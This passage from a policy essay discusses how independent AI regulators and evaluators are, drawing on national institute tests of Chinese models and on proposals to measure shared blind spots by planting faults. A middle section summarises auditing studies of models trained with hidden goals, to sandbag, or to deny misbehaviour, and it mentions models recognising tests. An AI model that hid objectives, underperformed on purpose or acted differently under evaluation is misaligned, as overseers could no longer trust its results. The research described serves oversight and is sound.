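UK AISI tested two of the same models. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performed much like Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on 70 short cyber tasks, which matches CAISI's finding about the model's cyber abilities. In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks. CAISI's estimate of eight months also covered science, mathematics, reasoning and programming, so the two figures do not conflict.

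The agreement on GLM-5.2 is useful because the short British tasks differed from CAISI's tests. The verdict on Kimi K3 is less useful as a second opinion because the two institutes produced it together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It gives a single set of conclusions, so readers can't tell whether the institutes would have disagreed if they had worked separately.

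Chinese bodies have tested some of these companies' models too, but their results are hard to compare with American ones. In July 2025 CAICT assessed 15 programming models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. Because it did not name the models, nobody can check whether CAISI would have ranked them in the same order.

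The exception is R1, a DeepSeek model that both sides tested by name. CAISI criticised it for repeating Communist Party narratives, while CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group objected that 6 per cent of its reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which they called a new kind of content risk. A model could satisfy one government's rules on political content by breaking the other's. Such disagreement reflects different laws and is weak evidence of whether either regulator is independent of developers.

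The two sides seem closer on security. CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced 200 per cent more harmful content under attack, and CAISI also found Chinese models of that period easy to manipulate. This agreement is more informative than their disagreement about politics because CAICT had no obvious reason to exaggerate a Chinese product's weakness. However, the model is again unnamed.

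### A separate motive without access

A rival government may want to find flaws in the other country's best models but usually cannot test them. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. A Chinese institute is even less likely to get the early access that Britain briefly lost.

This removes most of the benefit in the earlier example. If the tenth regulator could test only one in ten important models, the chance that no uncaptured regulator had examined a given model would be

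0.05 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.046.

That is barely better than 0.05, and far from the 0.01 that a rival with full access would provide.

Diplomacy is unlikely to close the gap soon. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI, ending what Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) calls a two-year freeze. But MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advised negotiators to exclude access to American models from the talks. That advice is realistic because each side suspects the other of seeking an advantage, but it leaves each government relying on what the other chooses to disclose.

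Open-weight models are the main exception, because any government can test them without the developer's permission and repeat another country's tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are all open-weight, which is why so much of the evidence above concerns Chinese models. The strongest American models are closed, so American officials can examine China's best public models much more thoroughly than Chinese officials can examine America's.

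The UK institute estimated in 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A rival state could therefore study a new hacking ability in an open-weight model about half a year after it first appeared in a closed American model, too late to influence the closed model's release. Studying the open-weight model would also reveal little about whether the closed model deceives its users, since two models with similar skills can behave differently.

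The estimate is based on two open-weight models and does not cover biology or loss of control. The institute also warns that future open models may not repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

Foreign testers can sometimes examine an open-weight model before its release becomes irreversible. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and the British and American institutes reported on the model between those dates. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of safety work. But CAISI avoided Z.ai's online service when it tested GLM-5.2, and the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited the tests the two institutes could run.

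China might also close this route. The American think tank CNAS (2026) cites a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. China then introduced AI export controls in the autumn, although Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* concludes that they do not end open-weight releases.

### National bias and industry capture

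A government that is hard for foreign companies to capture may still favour its own. CAISI's mandate includes evaluating the systems of "adversary" countries and helping to secure American dominance of international standards. In NIST's list of CAISI publications since mid-2025, all the assessments of named models concern Chinese models. CAISI also tests American models, but the public learns much less about their flaws.

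Politicians can also use accurate findings selectively. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that after the first DeepSeek evaluation, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called reliance on such models "dangerous and shortsighted". But when a model is worse at hacking, that is a commercial weakness and a safety advantage. On one test of building cyberattacks, CAISI gave the Chinese model GLM-5.2 a score of 21 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57 per cent. Politicians could use this result to argue that Chinese models are inferior or that American ones are dangerous.

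A numerical example shows how to interpret verdicts from biased regulators. Suppose one Chinese model in ten is dangerous. An American regulator, inclined to find fault, condemns 95 per cent of the dangerous models and 40 per cent of the safe ones. A Chinese regulator, inclined to protect its industry, condemns 60 per cent of the dangerous models and 5 per cent of the safe ones. Apart from these biases, their judgements are independent.

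| Verdicts on the Chinese model | Chance that it is dangerous |
|---|---|
| None yet | 10% |
| American regulator condemns it | 21% |
| Chinese regulator condemns it | 57% |
| Both condemn it | 76% |
| American condemns it, Chinese approves it | 10% |

With these figures, the last pair of verdicts does not change the chance of danger, because the two biases would often produce that disagreement whether or not the model was dangerous. A verdict against the regulator's own interest is much more informative. If the American regulator approved the Chinese model, the chance of danger would fall below 1 per cent, even without a Chinese opinion. Agreement between rivals is valuable mainly because at least one of them must have decided against its bias.

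The example assumes that the rivals use different evidence. If both ran the same public test and the model recognised it, their agreement would add little evidence. Zhou Bowen has called for countries to explore recognising one another's evaluation results. This would save work, but it could remove the second test, as mutual recognition did with airliners.

Rivalry can also make both governments lenient at home. A developer in either country can argue that strict rules would let the other country win, and this can work in Washington and Beijing at the same time. Competition then becomes a shared cause of capture, even if no company has influenced both governments. The American mandate's opposition to burdensome regulation fits this pattern. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also describes China as trying to improve frontier safety without heavy-handed intervention. Both governments may have other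 good reasons for restraint, so capture is a plausible risk here but is not proven.

### Countries without a leading developer

Governments with no major AI company of their own have less reason to favour either side. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) calls them AI middle powers. Its sample includes the European Union. It treats France and Canada as borderline cases because Mistral and Cohere build general-purpose models below the frontier.

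Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Eleven cover all four, but only five have more than one provision in each. Just 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Almost none of the evaluation bodies has the power to act on its findings.

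Self-assessment was the default in the mapped jurisdictions, as it is in China's filing system. If twenty governments rely on the same developer's account of the same model, they share a single check, performed by the company they regulate. Their different laws and political interests would make little difference to what they learned about the model.

Middle powers could do better with modest resources, because they can download open-weight models and buy access to many closed ones. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that Britain, with its technically respected institute, should not follow if the United States tightens restrictions on Chinese models. A country that kept using models from both sides could also compare them without relying on either government's account.

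That position may become harder to hold. Semafor, citing Reuters, reports that the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose a side in the AI competition and stay out of Beijing's framework. A middle power that agreed might get better access to American models, but others could more easily dismiss its verdicts on Chinese models as political.

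## How independence could be built and measured

Regulators that work under different laws and rival governments can still overlook the same dangers. Researchers could test for this directly by hiding known faults, asking several regulators to search for them without conferring, and counting how often the regulators miss the same ones.

### Planting known faults

Researchers could plant the faults in a model or in a document. They can train a small model to misbehave in a particular way and to deny it when asked. They can also alter a developer's safety report, for example by deleting an incident or changing a figure so that the conclusion no longer follows. An altered report takes much less work to produce, and it tests how well an institute judges evidence that it can't check against the model.

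Suppose organisers plant 40 faults and two institutes each miss ten. If their misses are unrelated, there should be about 2.5 faults that both of them miss. If there are seven, the correlation between their misses is

(7/40 − 0.25²) / (0.25 × 0.75) = 0.6.

By the earlier formula, the two institutes then count as only 1.25 independent ones. The seven faults may also show what to change. If most of them appear only in Telugu conversations, both institutes need Telugu speakers more than new software.

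The test needs many faults. With only eight, two institutes that each missed two would have a 46 per cent chance of sharing at least one miss by luck alone.

Kalkar and colleagues recommend proficiency tests for evaluators, like those that forensic laboratories take, and suggest hiding some of them in routine work. An announced test would reveal honest errors but probably not capture, because an evaluator that softens its findings to keep a developer's goodwill has no reason to do so when everyone knows the fault was planted. Hidden tests are harder to arrange. Planting a fault in a genuine assessment would usually require the developer's help, and the organisers would have to disclose the fault before anyone acted on the report.

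### What researchers have tested so far

No published test appears to have had several national institutes or evaluation organisations search separately for the same planted faults. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams of researchers a model with a secret goal. Three teams found the goal, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. One goal is not enough to measure correlation, but the result suggests that ten institutes with only query access might all have missed it. Taylor, Black and colleagues used only one searching team in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), so their experiment can't show how often two teams would fail together.

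The best data come from *AuditBench*, for which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as deferring too readily to users or opposing AI regulation. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time when it could only chat with the model, and 30.9 per cent when it could also read test conversations from Petri, Anthropic's auditing software.

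The two methods were better at finding different behaviours. The agent identified deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts with Petri and 17 with chat alone. It identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 37 of 64 attempts with Petri and 60 with chat alone. If separate attempts fail independently, two chat-only investigations would both miss a given one of these behaviours 27 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 15 per cent for one investigation of each kind. These two behaviours are extreme examples, but they show how a method that is slightly worse overall can still be a better second check than repeating the first method.

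The same agent did all the searching, so the experiment compared tools, not organisations. Success also depended on how researchers planted the fault. The best tool found 87 per cent of the behaviours in some models that had learned them from written descriptions. But its advantage over plain chat largely disappeared in models that had learned from examples and had the strongest training against confessing. A planted-fault test could therefore overstate an institute's ability to find real faults if they are harder to find than planted ones.

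### Estimating how many faults remain

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults. Biologists have a similar problem when they count wild animals, and solve it with capture–recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) describes how software engineers use the method, treating each inspector's list of faults as a catch.

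For example, one team finds 20 faults in a model, another finds 15, and ten are on both lists.

| | Second team found it | Second team missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First team found it | 10 | 10 |
| First team missed it | 5 | Unknown |

The second team found half of the faults on the first team's list. If it also found half of all the faults, its 15 imply a total of 30:

N = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30.

The teams found 25 different faults between them, so about five should remain.

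This estimate assumes that the teams searched independently. The more alike the teams are, the more it tends to understate the number of faults. If the model had 60 faults, independent teams that found 20 and 15 of them would have about five in common. But teams with the same software and training might look in the same places and have ten in common. The formula would still give a total of 30, and the teams would think that five faults remained when there were 35.

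Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on real inspections of software requirements. The estimates were generally too low, and could be much too low with fewer than four inspectors. Briand's team recommends a version that allows for some faults being harder to find than others. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a review which found that software inspections catch only 57 per cent of defects on average.

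Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how many people have a disease or inject drugs, and their lists can also be too similar. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* warns that the hospital doctors who record an infection are often the ones who report it to other registers, and recommends at least three sources. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* points out that researchers with only two sources cannot test whether they are independent. With three, they can estimate which pairs overlap too much and correct for it, as *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* does. But a third AI evaluator that misses the same problems as the other two would only make the wrong estimate look more certain.

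Planting known faults in a model can help estimate how many real faults two teams have missed. If the teams together find half of the planted faults and 25 real ones, the model probably has about 50 real faults. This works even if the teams share a blind spot, provided that the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones.

### A right to evidence

These measurements can show that regulators miss the same things, but the remedy depends on the cause. If they all lack the same evidence because developers won't share it, they need a legal right to demand it. Kalkar and colleagues propose a procedure for using such a right. Before testing, the evaluator would list the evidence it needs, and an oversight body would decide whether the request was proportionate. If the developer objected, an arbitrator would make a binding decision.

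Evaluators could also conclude that they had too little evidence to judge, so a developer couldn't pass an evaluation by withholding information. Institutes without legal powers could adopt this practice immediately. It would be most useful if other governments treated that conclusion as a warning instead of waiting for a more favourable report.

### Who pays evaluators and who chooses them

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay a compulsory levy into a common fund. Public companies in the United States already pay for the body that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992. The fund's administrator would choose an evaluator for each assessment and pay it for completing agreed stages, whatever its findings. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest but could not pick a replacement. The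 fund would reserve some money for repeat assessments that neither the developer nor the original evaluator could veto.

A voluntary fund would be weaker. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board still depends on Meta for further money.

A common fund would stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, but its administrator would be a new shared cause of failure. A captured administrator could give every important assessment to the most lenient evaluators. Separate national funds or choosing among qualified evaluators by lot would each reduce this risk.

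### The environmental audit trial in Gujarat

The best evidence for these changes comes from pollution control. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial of a different system, which the researchers conducted with the regulator.

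The trial covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010, and about half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, they reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit, while repeat measurements found 59 per cent of readings above it. The usual price of an audit was less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors probably took none.

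The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop in pollution came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors. Having 42 firms in the first year hadn't prevented false reports, because they all needed to please the factories that hired them. This is close to correlated capture, since one payment rule distorted the judgements of many separate firms.

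The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they couldn't measure the effect of each one. Paying auditors for accuracy probably helped, since the pollution they reported rose sharply when the payments began. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. The trial lasted only two years, and they warn that auditors and the engineers who check them might eventually collude.

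The results should transfer best to AI audits that developers pay for, such as those Illinois will require from 2028. They are less relevant to METR, which takes no money from developers. But independent assignment could still help, because METR would have less reason to protect its relationship with a company that couldn't choose whom to invite next.

Paying evaluators for accuracy would be harder to copy. The engineers in Gujarat could remeasure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument, but AI evaluators have no agreed way to measure whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. If they earned more for agreeing with a second evaluator, they would have a reason to use the same methods and would make more of the same mistakes. Planted faults would be a better basis for bonuses, because the organisers know the right answers.

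Gujarat's regulator could also have a plant's electricity cut off, while most AI safety institutes can't impose any penalty. More truthful reports might therefore change developers' behaviour less. Random assignment offers little protection when only two or three organisations are qualified to do the work.

### Jobs, training and separate tests

Waiting periods could weaken the influence of future employers. Brundage and colleagues recommend them both for evaluators who join developers and for developers' staff who become evaluators. Governments might have to pay people while they wait. If 35 of the roughly 350 people at the institutes and METR left for developers each year, paying each of them £145,000 for a year's wait would cost about £5 million. Losing the work of 35 experienced people for a year would probably matter more than the money.

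Waiting periods would not change what specialists learn in training. Part of a levy could pay for new training programmes, staffed by people who did not train in the existing ones. Kalkar and colleagues would reserve some of their common fund for training and new evaluators, and keep decisions about these grants separate from decisions about licences and contracts. New programmes would take years to produce experienced evaluators, so governments can't rely on them to make next year's tests more independent.

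Institutes could diversify their tests sooner. As a modest kind of forced diversity, each could reserve a fifth of its testing time for people who had not seen the network's common protocol, since reading it first might lead them to look in the same places as other testers.

Suppose the common protocol misses the same 20 per cent of dangers at every institute, and each institute's separate tests catch a tenth of those. If the separate tests succeed independently and one institute's warning is enough, ten institutes would together miss only about 7 per cent of dangers. Even if having less time for the common protocol made it miss 22 per cent, the ten institutes would together miss less than 8 per cent.

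### What independence costs

If ten institutes each reserved a fifth of their time for separate tests, those tests would take as much time as two institutes have in total. Developers' staff would also have to help more evaluators. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that assessments inside a company can slow or displace other work, and suggest saving time with standard contracts and dedicated contacts at the company.

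Giving more evaluators deep access also creates more places from which secrets or model weights could leak. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators in a developer's offices may see sensitive information by accident. Developers could supervise them, keep them away from unrelated work and limit what they take with them. But these precautions can reduce independence, because a company that supervises evaluators can also influence what they look at.

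When regulators use different tests, their results are harder to compare and they get more false alarms. A warning from one test should therefore lead to a second test with another method before anyone blocks a release.

Dividing experts among too many teams can do more harm than good. In a hypothetical country, 20 specialists in biological risks miss 10 per cent of dangers when they work as one team. In two teams of ten, each team misses 25 per cent, but both miss only about 6 per cent if their misses are independent. In four teams of five, each team misses 60 per cent, and all four miss about 13 per cent on the same assumption, which is more than the single team missed.

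### One more regulator or a different one

A network of nine similar regulators could spend money on adding a tenth or on making one of the nine different. In the earlier example, each regulator has a 0.2 probability of capture, and a shared cause captures all of them with probability 0.05. The different regulator would still have a 0.2 probability of capture, but its capture would be independent of the others'.

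| | Chance that all are captured | Chance that a majority are captured | Effective number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine similar regulators | 5% | 5.7% | 3.4 |
| Ten similar regulators | 5% | 5.2% | 3.5 |
| Eight similar regulators and one different | 1% | 5.8% | 3.9 |

If a tenth similar regulator is added to the nine, the chance that all of them are captured falls by only about one in 20 million. Making one of the nine different from the others lowers that chance far more. Even if the different regulator were much easier to capture, with a 60 per cent chance of being captured, the chance that all nine are captured would still fall to 3 per cent.

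But if a majority decides, making one regulator different doesn't help, because the shared cause still captures the other eight. Adding the tenth regulator helps slightly, because a majority is then six instead of five. With nine regulators, at least five would have to be outside the shared cause to prevent it from capturing a majority by itself.

Making a regulator different from the others is also harder than the example suggests. If the shared cause were an outside evaluator, new software would not protect a regulator that still relied on that evaluator. But a partial change could be worthwhile. If the shared cause reached the ninth regulator only half the time, the chance that all nine were captured would be about 3 per cent.
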